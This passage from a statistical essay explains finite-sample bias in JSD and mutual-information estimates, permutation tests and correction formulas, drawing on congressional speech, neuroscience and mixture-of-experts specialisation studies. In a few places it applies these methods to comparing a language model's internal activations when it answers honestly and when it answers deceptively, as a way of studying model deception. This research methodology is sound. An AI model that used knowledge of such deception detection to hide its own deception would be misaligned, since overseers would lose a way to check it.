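$$u_{ij} = \alpha_j + x_i\gamma_j + \varphi_j r_i$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the phrase's general popularity, $x_i\gamma_j$ is the effect of the speaker's characteristics (state, region, chamber, gender and whether the speaker's party holds the majority), and $r_i$ is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. The number $\varphi_j$ is the party difference that remains after allowing for those characteristics.

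Leaving aside a tiny penalty on the other terms, the fitting procedure looks for the values that minimise

$$\sum_j\left[\sum_i\left(m_i e^{u_{ij}} - c_{ij}u_{ij}\right) + \lambda_j|\varphi_j|\right]$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times speaker $i$ used phrase $j$ and $m_i$ is the speaker's total number of phrases. The inner sum is small when the model predicts the observed counts well. The last term adds a cost for every party difference in the model. If Republicans say a phrase three times and Democrats never do, a party difference improves the fit only slightly, so the cheapest solution is usually to set $\varphi_j$ to zero and treat the phrase as neutral. A difference of 300 uses against 30 improves the fit by much more than it costs.

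To choose the penalty for each phrase, they began with a $\lambda_j$ large enough to force $\varphi_j$ to zero, lowered it in steps, and refitted the model each time. They kept the version with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra parameter. Finally, they put the fitted probabilities into the formula for $\pi$. The expression above approximates the phrase counts as separate Poisson variables, which allowed them to fit hundreds of thousands of phrases in parallel.

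When parties were assigned at random, the penalised series had very little bias. When Gentzkow and colleagues reduced $\lambda_j$ almost to zero, the estimator again behaved like the plug-in estimator, so the improvement came from the penalty rather than the rest of the model. Their simulations suggest that the penalised estimate is slightly too low and the leave-out estimate slightly too high.

They also checked all three methods on speakers whose speech was not used to estimate $\rho_j$. They divided the speakers into five groups, learned which phrases were partisan from four of them, and tested this on the fifth. The plug-in estimate had greatly overstated how well an observer could guess a new speaker's party. The leave-out and penalised estimates were close to the results on new speakers.

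### The corrected history

The corrected estimate of partisanship was low and nearly constant for more than a century, then rose steeply from the early 1990s. Gentzkow and colleagues express partisanship as the probability that an observer would assign to the speaker's true party after hearing one minute of speech, or about 33 phrases. This probability was 0.54 in 1873–74, 0.57 in 1989–90 and 0.73 in 2007–08.

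If 33 phrases raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.54, a single phrase raises it by about 0.001. In the table above, the plug-in bias for the same Congress is about 0.10, roughly eighty times the real difference for a single phrase.

The rise in estimated partisanship after 1990 was much larger than the confidence intervals and appeared in every version of the model. However, removing the speaker characteristics raised the estimates, and adding more characteristics lowered them.

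Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, reanalysed part of the data with a model fitted without party labels. They kept the processed speeches and two-word phrases, but used only the Senate from 1981 to 2017 and a vocabulary of 12,527 phrases. Their model learns 25 topics from the text, whereas Gentzkow and colleagues defined 22 by hand. It also places each senator on a single scale, based on the phrases the senator favours within each topic. They used the party labels only afterwards, to measure partisanship as the absolute gap between the average Republican and average Democratic positions.

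The estimated gap between the parties was not noteworthy before the 1990s, then rose rapidly to a peak around 2010 and declined slightly. The model does not use party labels, so it cannot treat chance differences between the parties as partisan phrases. However, with 50 senators a side and positions that have a standard deviation of 1, the absolute gap would still average about 0.16 by chance if party made no difference. This excess can't easily explain the rise, because the number of senators hardly changes.

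The agreement is good evidence for a rise in the 1990s, but it does not test whether the century before 1981 was flat. *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (2025), the published version of the reanalysis, covers the same period and reaches the same conclusion. Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues call it a replication "in the wide sense", meaning that they changed the method as well as repeating the analysis.

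### The permutation test

Researchers can run the random-party check on almost any comparison between two groups. For activations recorded under honest and deceptive conditions, the procedure is:

1. Compute the statistic, such as the JSD at one layer, with the real labels.
2. Pool the recordings from both conditions.
3. Shuffle the labels, keeping the same number in each condition.
4. Recompute the statistic in exactly the same way.
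5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 999.

The values from the shuffled data form the permutation baseline, which shows how the statistic behaves in this dataset when labels are unrelated to activations. The baseline includes the effects of sample size, empty categories and smoothing, so the analyst doesn't need a formula for any of them. The analyst should usually shuffle the labels of whole prompts rather than tokens, just as Gentzkow and colleagues reassigned whole speakers rather than single phrases.

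The p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the real one if the labels made no difference. With $m$ shuffles, of which $b$ give a value at least as large as the real one, it is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why we add 1 to both $b$ and $m$. If the labels make no difference, the real value is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled values. It is therefore equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top $b+1$ is $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

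Many analysts use $b/m$ instead, which produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate is 9.5%. The problem gets worse when an analyst tests many things at once. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

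Some statisticians object to the extra 1. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes Pesarin and Salmaso's argument that when the groups truly differ, the real value comes from a different distribution than the shuffled values and so doesn't belong among them. That is correct, but a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the groups don't differ, so the argument doesn't affect the error rate.

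The smallest possible p-value also depends on the number of different ways to assign the labels. With three prompts in each condition there are only 20 ways, and swapping the names of the two conditions leaves the JSD unchanged. The p-value therefore can't go below 2/20, or 0.1, however many shuffles the analyst runs.

### When shuffling is fair

The test is valid if, when there is no real difference, the recordings are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from a single distribution, but not for recordings that differ systematically in a way that affects the statistic.

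Length is a common example. In the earlier case of 2,000 tokens of ordinary answers and 200 tokens of refusals, identical routing over 128 experts gave an average JSD of about 0.087. If each condition contains the same number of responses and the analyst shuffles whole responses, long and short ones mix, so each shuffled group has around 1,100 tokens and the average JSD is only 0.029. The unshuffled JSD will then look far too large to be chance, although the conditions differ only in length. Cutting every response to the same number of tokens before the test avoids this.

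Many experiments are paired, with a model answering the same question once honestly and once deceptively. The analyst should then shuffle within pairs, tossing a coin for each question to decide whether to swap its two labels. Each group still contains one answer to every question, as in the real comparison. If the analyst shuffles freely instead, some questions end up with both answers in the same group. With ten questions, there are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty answers equally, and only about one in 180 keeps every pair split. The others add differences in topic that the real comparison didn't have, which tends to raise the baseline and can hide a real effect.

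The same idea works for larger groups. An analyst who worries that party differences in speech are really regional differences could shuffle party labels only among speakers from the same region.

### Subtracting the baseline or computing a p-value

The permutation baseline has two uses, and it is easy to confuse them. Subtracting its mean from the real value gives an estimate of how large the difference is. A p-value shows how often chance alone would produce a value as large as the real one. Take the layer with 128 equally used experts again, and suppose that two studies both find an excess of 0.010 nats:

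| Tokens a side | Baseline mean | Baseline standard deviation | Real value | Excess | p-value with 999 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.195 | 0.020 | 0.205 | 0.010 | about 0.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The estimated difference is the same in both studies, but in the smaller one chance would produce it about three times in ten. The larger study provides good evidence of a difference, though a very small one, about 1.4% of the maximum JSD. A chart of only the corrected values would make the two studies look equally convincing, and a list of p-values would not show how small the effect is.

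Subtraction is also only approximate, because it assumes that the bias is the same whether or not the conditions differ. This is reasonable for small differences but fails for large ones. If the honest condition used 64 of the experts and the deceptive condition used the other 64, the plug-in JSD would exactly equal the true value, $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), and subtracting a baseline of about 0.195 would reduce it to about 0.5. When the true difference is close to zero, some corrected values will be negative. These are best left as they are, because replacing them with zero makes the average too high again.

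### A difference without an explanation

A small p-value means the labels are associated with the activations, but it doesn't identify the reason. Shuffling breaks the link between the label and everything that goes with it. In Congress, members from different regions tend to belong to different parties and to use different phrases. A free shuffle of party labels would therefore give a small p-value even if party itself had no effect on speech. The same applies to the confounds described earlier, such as a persona prompt that accompanies every false answer.

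Gentzkow and colleagues needed other evidence to interpret the rise they had found. Most of the rise came from differences in the phrases the parties used within a topic, rather than in the topics they chose. Its timing matched the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House with a platform called the Contract with America and used focus groups to find language that appealed to voters. C-SPAN began live television coverage of the House in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, too early to be the immediate cause, although the coverage may have made carefully chosen phrases more useful. Gentzkow and colleagues think new techniques of political persuasion are the most likely immediate cause, but say they can't settle the question.

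## Information in the firing of neurons, and formulas that correct the bias

Neuroscientists encountered the same bias in the 1990s, when they measured how much a neuron's activity reveals about what an animal sees or touches. They shuffle labels too, and they have also developed formulas that estimate the bias and remove most of it.

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a sequence of spikes is a spike train. In a typical experiment, a researcher presents each of several stimuli to an animal many times and records the spike train on every trial. The researcher then divides a short stretch of time into bins and notes which bins contain a spike. Ten bins allow 1,024 patterns, but an experiment may have only a few dozen trials per stimulus.

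### How many bits a spike train carries

The mutual information between the stimulus $S$ and the response $R$ is

$$I(S;R) = H(R) - H(R|S)$$

where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the responses over all trials and $H(R|S)$ is the average entropy of the responses to a single stimulus. Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009), in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG*, call the second term noise entropy, because it measures how much responses vary when the stimulus stays the same. If there are two equally frequent stimuli, $I(S;R)$ is the JSD between their response distributions. Stimuli then correspond to behavioural conditions, response patterns to experts, and trials to tokens.

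As with the JSD, the plug-in estimate of information is too high, because the method underestimates the noise entropy by more than the response entropy. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, simulate a neuron that fires anywhere from 0 to 9 spikes with equal probability, whichever of two stimuli is present, so the true information is zero. Over 5,000 repetitions of a simulation with 40 trials per stimulus, the average estimate was positive.

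Treves and Panzeri (1995), in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated the bias as a series in the inverse of the sample size. Its leading term, in nats, is

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_s (R_s - 1) - (R-1)\right]$$

where $N$ is the total number of trials, $R_s$ is the number of patterns that stimulus $s$ can produce, and $R$ is the number that any stimulus can produce. With two stimuli, $n$ trials of each and the same $K$ patterns for both, this is $(K-1)/4n$, the formula derived earlier for the JSD. For the simulated neuron it gives 0.056 nats, or 0.08 bits.

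The bias can lead to the wrong answer to a question neuroscientists have long debated, which is whether the timing of spikes carries information beyond their number. Suppose a researcher records four time bins, with 50 trials for each of two stimuli. There are 5 possible spike counts but 16 possible timing patterns, so the bias is about 0.03 bits for counts and 0.11 bits for timing. Timing would seem to carry an extra 0.08 bits even if the neuron's firing did not depend on the stimulus.

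*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons between single neurons and pairs have the same problem. A pair has more possible responses than either neuron alone, so the estimate of its information is more biased, and the excess looks like information from the neurons' interaction. In the paper's simulations, the bias was also larger when the true information was low.

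*Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* (2020) shows that when every recorded response is different, as can happen when there are many possible patterns, the plug-in information equals the entropy of the stimulus. This is its maximum, and it is reached whatever the real relation between stimulus and response. An analyst could easily create the same problem with a language model by treating each token's whole set of experts as one category. A router that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible sets, so nearly every token could have its own, and the JSD would then be close to $\ln 2$ for any two conditions.

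### Adding back the missing entropy

The simplest correction, Miller-Madow, adds the leading term of the bias back to each plug-in entropy:

$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2n}$$

Here $m$ is the number of categories with a non-zero probability. The analyst usually doesn't know $m$ and instead uses the number of categories that appear in the sample.

The layer from before has 128 equally used experts, with 200 tokens sampled in each condition. The average plug-in JSD is 0.1948 nats, although the true value is zero. Each sample contains 101.3 of the experts on average, and the 400 pooled tokens contain 122.4. Miller-Madow therefore adds $100.3/400 = 0.2508$ to the entropy of each condition and $121.4/800 = 0.1518$ to the entropy of the average distribution. The difference between these corrections, 0.0990, lowers the JSD to 0.096 nats, so about half of the bias remains.

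For two samples of equal size, this correction is the number of experts that appear in both samples, minus one, divided by $4n$. It therefore shrinks as more experts are absent from one sample or the other, which is when the bias is largest.

If the analyst uses the true count of 128 instead, the additions are 0.3175 and 0.1588, and the JSD falls to 0.036, which is much better. The number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model is public, but it doesn't show how many the router uses often enough to matter. In the uneven layer described earlier, where eight experts handle 90% of the tokens, the plug-in JSD is only about 0.07. Subtracting 0.159 gives about −0.09, which is too low, while counting only the observed experts leaves about 0.06, which is too high.

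The Panzeri-Treves correction (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) uses the same formula with a better count of the patterns a stimulus can produce. The observed count is too low because some possible patterns will be missing from the data. A Bayesian procedure therefore estimates the number of possible patterns from the number that occurred. In the even layer, if 200 tokens used 101 experts, an analyst who assumed equal use would estimate about 128 in total. The estimate is less reliable when many patterns are rare, because a sample gives little information about how many rare patterns exist. The formula also assumes that every possible response occurs many times.

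### Using smaller samples to predict larger ones

An analyst can also estimate the bias by observing how the result changes when there is less data. The jackknife does this by removing one token at a time. If $\hat H_{-j}$ is the plug-in entropy without token $j$, the corrected entropy is

$$\hat H_{\text{J}} = n\hat H - \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat H_{-j}$$

Suppose the bias is exactly $a/n$ for some constant $a$. Then the first term contains an error of $n \cdot a/n = a$ and the second an error of $(n-1)\cdot a/(n-1) = a$, so the errors cancel. The analyst doesn't need to know $a$ or the number of categories.

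Quadratic extrapolation uses bigger steps. As Ince and colleagues describe it, the analyst computes the information from all the data, from two halves and from four quarters, averages the halves and the quarters, and fits the three values to

$$I_{\text{plug-in}} = I_{\text{true}} + \frac{a}{N} + \frac{b}{N^2}$$

With these sample sizes, fitting the curve gives a corrected value, $I_{\text{true}}$, equal to 8/3 of the full-data value, minus twice the average for halves, plus a third of the average for quarters.

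The table gives the exact average JSD after each correction for the even layer. The true value is zero throughout.

| Correction | 200 tokens a side | 40 tokens a side |
|---|---|---|
| None (plug-in) | 0.195 | 0.513 |
| Miller-Madow, observed experts | 0.096 | 0.461 |
| Miller-Madow, all 128 experts | 0.036 | −0.281 |
| Jackknife | 0.004 | 0.370 |
| Quadratic extrapolation | −0.004 | 0.392 |

At 200 tokens, the jackknife and the extrapolation both appear to work very well. The jackknife's accuracy is partly luck, because it overestimates each entropy by about 0.015 and those errors mostly cancel in the JSD. At 40 tokens, both methods leave more than 70% of the false difference. The plug-in JSD levels off at very small sample sizes, and a curve fitted to that flat stretch extrapolates to the wrong value.

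In *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* (2022), Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv found the same weakness in recordings of neurons that fire rarely. They note that earlier extrapolations used a function that goes to infinity as the sample shrinks. A similar function with an upper limit fitted the small samples better and was consistently more accurate.

Extrapolation needs samples large enough that the bias is already shrinking steadily, and that size may be impractical. Farnia and colleagues measured the diversity of image datasets with an entropy-based score, which was still rising noticeably at 20,000 images, the most they could process.

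### Estimating what the sample missed

Chao-Shen starts from the categories that appear exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of them, the observed categories together have an estimated probability of $C = 1 - f_1/n$, known as the coverage. The analyst multiplies every observed share $\hat p_i$ by $C$, which leaves room for unseen categories, and then gives extra weight to categories that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

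$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_i \frac{C\hat p_i \ln (C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-C\hat p_i)^n}$$

The denominator is the estimated probability that category $i$ appears in the sample. If that probability is one half, the category counts double, to make up for a similar one that the sample missed.

In the even layer, about 42 experts appear once in a sample of 200, so the estimated coverage is 0.79, which is correct. But the average JSD is still about −0.04 nats, because the observed shares remain noisy after scaling. This noise makes both entropies too high, especially for the smaller samples. Chao-Shen depends on single appearances being a good guide to what is missing. It breaks down if every token lands in a different category, because the estimated coverage is then zero. It can also go wrong if tokens come in bursts. A rare expert that handles one unusual word may handle it five times in the same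 prompt, and then it no longer counts as rare.

James-Stein shrinkage pulls the observed shares towards a target, usually equal shares:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{\lambda}{K} + (1-\lambda)\hat p_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\sum_i \hat p_i^2}{(n-1)\sum_i (1/K-\hat p_i)^2}$$

with $\lambda$ capped at 1. This is the same as adding a constant to every count, except that the data choose the constant. If the shares are no more uneven than chance would make them, $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the analyst ends up with equal shares.

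Shrinkage gives a JSD close to zero for the even layer only because the target happens to be the true distribution. In the earlier example, where half the experts are three times as popular under honesty and the other half under deception, 200 tokens per condition give a $\lambda$ of about 0.72. Shrinkage then keeps only 28% of the real difference and, ignoring sampling noise, reduces the true JSD of 0.131 to about 0.010.

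The Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB) estimator is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, a set of assumptions about which distributions are likely. When $K$ is large, almost all distributions over the $K$ categories have nearly the same entropy, so a prior that treats them all as equally likely largely determines the estimate before any data are seen. NSB instead mixes many priors, some favouring even distributions and others favouring concentrated ones, with weights chosen to make every entropy about equally likely in advance. The estimate is the average entropy under this mixture after it is updated with the data.

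This estimator requires a good deal of numerical integration, but it doesn't need every category to appear many times. *Entropy and information in neural spike trains* (Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, 2004) tested it on synthetic data and real spike trains and found that it performed well even with too few data for ordinary methods. Its estimate depends mainly on how often categories repeat, so the data provide little information if no category appears twice. It can also be far off if the real distribution has a much longer tail than its prior assumes. *Bayesian entropy estimators for spike trains* (Park, Archer and Pillow, 2013) describes later estimators that follow the same approach.

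NSB estimates also retain some bias. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* (2023) used NSB to find the finest time scale at which spikes carry information about movement. The estimates often kept rising as the time bins got smaller, with no plateau, so the researchers subtracted the average estimate obtained from shuffled data. Part of the reason for the bias may be that information is a difference between two entropies, and a flat prior on each entropy doesn't give a flat prior on their difference.

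### Comparing the corrections on simulated neurons

Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, compared the Panzeri-Treves, quadratic extrapolation, NSB and Best Universal Bound methods. They also tested a newer shuffling procedure and recommended combining it with any of the four. The combination gave unbiased estimates with acceptable variance even when the number of trials per stimulus was only equal to the number of possible responses.

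Ince and colleagues simulated eight neurons that each either fired or stayed silent, giving 256 possible responses. The firing probabilities came from recordings of rats feeling 13 different whisker vibrations. Without correction, the bias became negligible only at about 8,200 trials per stimulus, or 32 per possible response. All the corrections they tried generally improved on the plug-in estimate, and NSB was especially effective. The shuffling procedure with Panzeri-Treves was accurate with about 256 trials per stimulus, a thirty-second of the data needed without correction, and took much less computation than NSB.

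This shuffling is different from a permutation test. It keeps the stimulus labels and shuffles each neuron's trials separately within one stimulus, which breaks up any tendency of the neurons to fire together. The information estimate becomes

$$I_{\text{sh}} = H(R) - H_{\text{ind}}(R|S) + H_{\text{sh}}(R|S) - H(R|S)$$

$H_{\text{sh}}$ is the entropy of the shuffled responses. $H_{\text{ind}}$ is the entropy they would have if the neurons were independent, calculated from each neuron's own firing probability. With unlimited data the two are equal and cancel. With limited data, $H_{\text{ind}}$ has little bias because it needs only eight probabilities per stimulus, but $H_{\text{sh}}$ has nearly the same large bias as $H(R|S)$, so most of the bias cancels.

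The shuffling procedure works well when neurons are only weakly correlated. It doesn't apply to a router that picks one expert per token, because that response has no separate parts to shuffle. If a router always picks exactly 8 experts, the response has separate parts, but they depend on each other, since choosing one expert leaves only 7 places for the others.

Magri and colleagues warn that how well a correction works depends on the statistics of the data, and that researchers had tested most corrections on spike trains. They therefore ran new tests before applying them to other brain signals. Anyone applying the corrections to routing distributions should do the same, by simulating samples with a known JSD, the actual number of tokens and a realistic imbalance between experts. Ince and colleagues add that such tests should examine the information itself. Information is a difference between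 two entropies, so an error that is trivial next to an entropy of several bits can be larger than the information.

### Why no formula removes the bias completely

Liam Paninski, a statistician and neuroscientist, showed in 2003 that no estimator of entropy is unbiased for every distribution. An estimator assigns a number to each possible sample, and its average is the sum of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the samples. With independent tokens, the probability of a sample is a product of the $p_i$, so the average is a polynomial in the $p_i$. Entropy is not a polynomial, because the slope of $-p\ln p$ becomes infinite as $p$ approaches zero and a polynomial's slope stays finite there. The average can therefore equal the entropy for some distributions but not for all. The JSD contains the same kind of term, so it has no unbiased estimator either.

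The bias can still be reduced, and theorists including Valiant and Valiant, and Jiao and colleagues, have worked out by how much. The plug-in estimate is accurate for every distribution only if the sample is large compared with $K$, while the best possible estimators need a sample that grows only in proportion to $K/\ln K$. They reduce the worst-case bias from about $K/n$ to about $K/(n\ln K)$.

For 128 experts, $K/\ln K$ is 26, and for 5,000 vocabulary clusters it is 587. These are not recommended sample sizes, because the theory leaves out a constant multiplier and the accuracy an analyst wants may require many times more data. A better estimator reduces the data needed by a factor of only about 5 for 128 experts and about 8.5 for 5,000 clusters, so it can't make up for having a hundredth of the data a study needs.

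### Negative values and extra scatter

An estimator that averages zero when the conditions are the same gives negative values about half the time. In the even layer with 200 tokens per condition, the jackknifed JSD is negative in nearly half of all repetitions. Replacing these values with zero would raise the average from 0.004 to about 0.014 nats, and an analyst who averaged over many layers would find a small difference everywhere. Negative values such as −0.02 should therefore be reported unchanged, with their margins of error.

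Corrections can also increase the scatter. The standard deviation of the plug-in JSD in the same layer is about 0.021 nats. Miller-Madow with a fixed count of 128 subtracts the same constant every time, so it leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Using the observed count raises it to about 0.025, and the jackknife raises it to about 0.031, about 50% above the plug-in value. The extra scatter is usually worth accepting when the bias is 0.195, but not with 20,000 tokens a side, where the bias is under 0.002.

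### A corrected size or a tested null

Ince and colleagues consider bias correction essential for comparing amounts of information between experiments, stimuli or behaviours. For detecting whether any relation exists, they recommend the uncorrected plug-in estimate because it has more statistical power. A permutation test compares the real value with shuffled values that have the same bias, so the bias doesn't affect the result, but the extra scatter from a correction reduces the test's power. A correction that only subtracts a constant doesn't change the result, because it shifts the real and shuffled values equally.

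Subtracting the average of the shuffled values is a popular bias correction, but it removes too much when the true difference is large. Panzeri and Treves explained why, and the reason follows from their formula. In the earlier example where honest and deceptive answers use separate sets of 64 experts, $R_s$ is 64 for both conditions and $R$ is 128, so with 200 tokens per condition the bias is $(63+63-127)/800$, which is almost zero. After shuffling, both groups can contain all 128 experts, and the formula gives a bias of 0.159.

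*Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* (2017) subtracted the average of 100 shuffles and found that this slightly underestimated the information when the true value was high and was less biased when it was low. Most disputes about internal differences in language models concern small effects, so subtracting a shuffled average is a reasonable default for them. For large effects, Panzeri-Treves or extrapolation should be more accurate if there are enough data.

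The same shuffles can be used to estimate the bias and to test whether a cell is informative. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* (2016) shuffled the labels 100 times for each cell, took the average shuffled value as the estimate of bias, and counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded the largest shuffled value at any time point.

Another advantage of shuffling for language models is that an analyst can shuffle whole prompts without knowing $n$, the number of independent observations. Every formula above requires $n$. Tokens in a prompt aren't independent, so an analyst who uses the number of tokens as $n$ will subtract too little bias.

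## Whether experts specialise: a simulated baseline and the choice of measure

Researchers disagree about what the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in. Some think experts cover broad subjects such as biology or coding, and others think they mostly respond to particular tokens and bits of syntax. Herbst and colleagues think both views are incomplete and argue that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics). Part of their evidence is a JSD for each expert, and they handled its finite-sample bias by simulating an expert with no speciality.

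### Scoring an expert against its layer

Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary by running k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. They repeated this for 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. One of the 10 clusters held fragments of words in general, while one of the 5,000 held only words like "bee", "bees" and "Honey".

They then ran a million tokens through the model and found the share of each expert's tokens that fell in each cluster. An expert's specialisation score is the JSD, in bits, between its shares and the layer's base rate, the average of the shares over all the layer's experts. The base rate is needed because common function words dominate ordinary text, so most experts handle many of them.

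The score comes in two versions. Routing specialisation uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert. Functional specialisation uses the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely to come next. Here are the scores for three experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model:

| Expert's apparent role | Version | 10 clusters | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | Routing | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
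| | Functional | 0.049 | 0.136 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing game rules | Routing | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.097 | 0.102 |
| | Functional | 0.106 | 0.156 | 0.332 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names | Routing | 0.112 | 0.165 | 0.186 | 0.176 |
| | Functional | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.130 |

In the model's late layers, functional scores were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But finite-sample bias also grows with the number of categories, so scores would rise in the same way even if the experts had no speciality.

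### The simulated random expert

For an expert that processed $n$ tokens, the baseline works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ tokens at random from the layer's base rate.
2. Compute the JSD between the drawn sample and the base rate.
3. Find the average of this JSD over all possible draws.
4. Subtract that average from the real expert's score.

Only one of the two distributions is a random sample here, so the earlier bias formula reduces to $(K-1)/8n$ nats. OLMoE sends each token to 8 of its 64 experts, so an average expert receives 125,000 of the million tokens. With 5,000 clusters, the score expected by chance for that expert is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits. The next table shows the exact score expected by chance, in bits, if all clusters are equally common.

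| Tokens the expert sees | 10 clusters | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.638 |

(For 1,000 tokens and 5,000 clusters, the formula gives 0.90 bits, which is much too high because most clusters are empty.)

Chance accounts for almost none of a functional score like 0.349 when an expert has an average load, but the baseline matters for experts that the router seldom uses. The score of an expert with 1,000 tokens and no speciality would rise from 0.002 to 0.638 as the clusters became finer, a steeper rise than for any of the three experts above. Routers don't distribute tokens evenly, so a layer could contain experts like this, and an uncorrected average would make the layer look more specialised than it is.

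The baseline assumes that an expert's tokens are independent draws, but they aren't if neighbouring tokens share a topic. When Herbst and colleagues labelled experts, they took one 32-token snippet from each document, and a million tokens gathered that way would come from 31,250 documents. In a bad case, all the tokens an expert receives from one snippet would count as a single observation. The average expert would then have at most 31,250 observations, and its chance score with 5,000 clusters would be at least 0.03 bits. That is still far below the functional scores, but about half of the LaTeX expert's routing score of 0.065.

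Functional specialisation has a further source of dependence, because one output vector promotes several tokens at once, often similar ones from the same cluster. Counting each promoted token as a separate draw would therefore make the baseline too low. Herbst and colleagues define $n$ as the number of tokens the expert processed, which is safer.

Subtraction can also remove too much, as it did when shuffled averages were used to correct bias. Suppose there are 5,000 equally common clusters, and an expert sees only 1,000 tokens, all from the same cluster. Its score of 0.999 bits is correct, because a sample from a single cluster has no sampling error. Subtracting 0.638 leaves 0.36. For an equally narrow expert with 125,000 tokens, subtraction would leave 0.99.

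Nguyen, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, offer a way round this. They were studying how to measure the agreement between two clusterings of the same data. When they assigned points to clusters at random, a popular agreement score rose with the number of clusters, even though its authors had already rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Their corrected score is

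$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{expected score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{expected score}}$$

For the narrow expert with 1,000 tokens, this correction gives $(0.999-0.638)/(1-0.638)$, or 0.997, while an expert at chance level still averages zero. However, corrected scores are still not fully comparable across different numbers of clusters. *FastAMI* (2023), which estimates the expected score by random sampling, notes that the corrected measure still favours larger numbers of clusters when clusterings are compared with a fixed reference.

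### Why finer clusters give higher scores

Some of the rise would remain with unlimited data. Suppose an expert's tokens are 30% about bees and 10% about wasps, while the base rate is 10% and 30%. If one cluster covers both insects, the share is 40% on each side and the difference disappears. Splitting a cluster can reveal a difference of this kind but can never lower the true JSD. A score that rises with the number of clusters is therefore partly built into the method, and the random-expert baseline doesn't remove this part because it isn't sampling error. (The five sets of clusters came from separate runs and don't nest exactly, so a small fall such as the one from 0.186 to 0.176 is possible.)

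The low scores with 10 clusters are more informative. Herbst and colleagues correctly reason that a broad subject specialist would score highly there. An expert with a single narrow speciality would too, because its cluster would mostly lie inside one of the ten broad ones. If the ten broad clusters were equally common, an expert that promoted only words about bees would score about 0.76 bits with 10 clusters and almost 1 with 5,000.

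The LaTeX expert scored 0.049 and 0.349. Mixing ordinary tokens with a single narrow speciality lowers both scores, but it produces this pair only if the broad cluster around that speciality makes up more than half of the layer's base rate. More likely, the expert promotes several narrow groups of tokens from different broad clusters.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue for a similar picture, in which each expert handles a collection of unrelated topics. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe each feature, sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning, and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. If an expert were devoted to one subject, its features would all fall into one cluster. The average was 10.8 clusters per expert in OLMoE and 11.3 in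 gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

These numbers should also be compared with chance. If 20 features fell at random into 50 equal clusters, they would occupy $50(1-0.98^{20})$, or about 16.6, clusters on average. The OLMoE experts are therefore a little over a third of the way from random scatter to a single subject. Unequal clusters would lower the chance value and put the experts closer to random. Lasy and colleagues are right that the single-subject account fits badly, though they also accept that experts keep some thematic coherence.

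The two groups disagree about how well a short description can capture an expert. Herbst and colleagues had one language model write a one-sentence label for each expert and a second model decide whether examples fitted the label. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the model finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. Most experts scored above 0.8. Half of the examples were true cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.67.

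Lasy and colleagues retested the method with 15 true cases in every 100, where always answering "yes" scores 0.26. The labels scored 0.305 on OLMoE, barely above that level, and 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b. Labels built from SAE features scored 0.602 and 0.492. The retest was also harder because it didn't restrict the true cases to text on which the expert had its strongest effect, and its judge had stricter instructions. The drop from 0.8 to 0.305 therefore doesn't show that the original result was wrong, although that result was weaker than it looked.

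### Dividing by entropy

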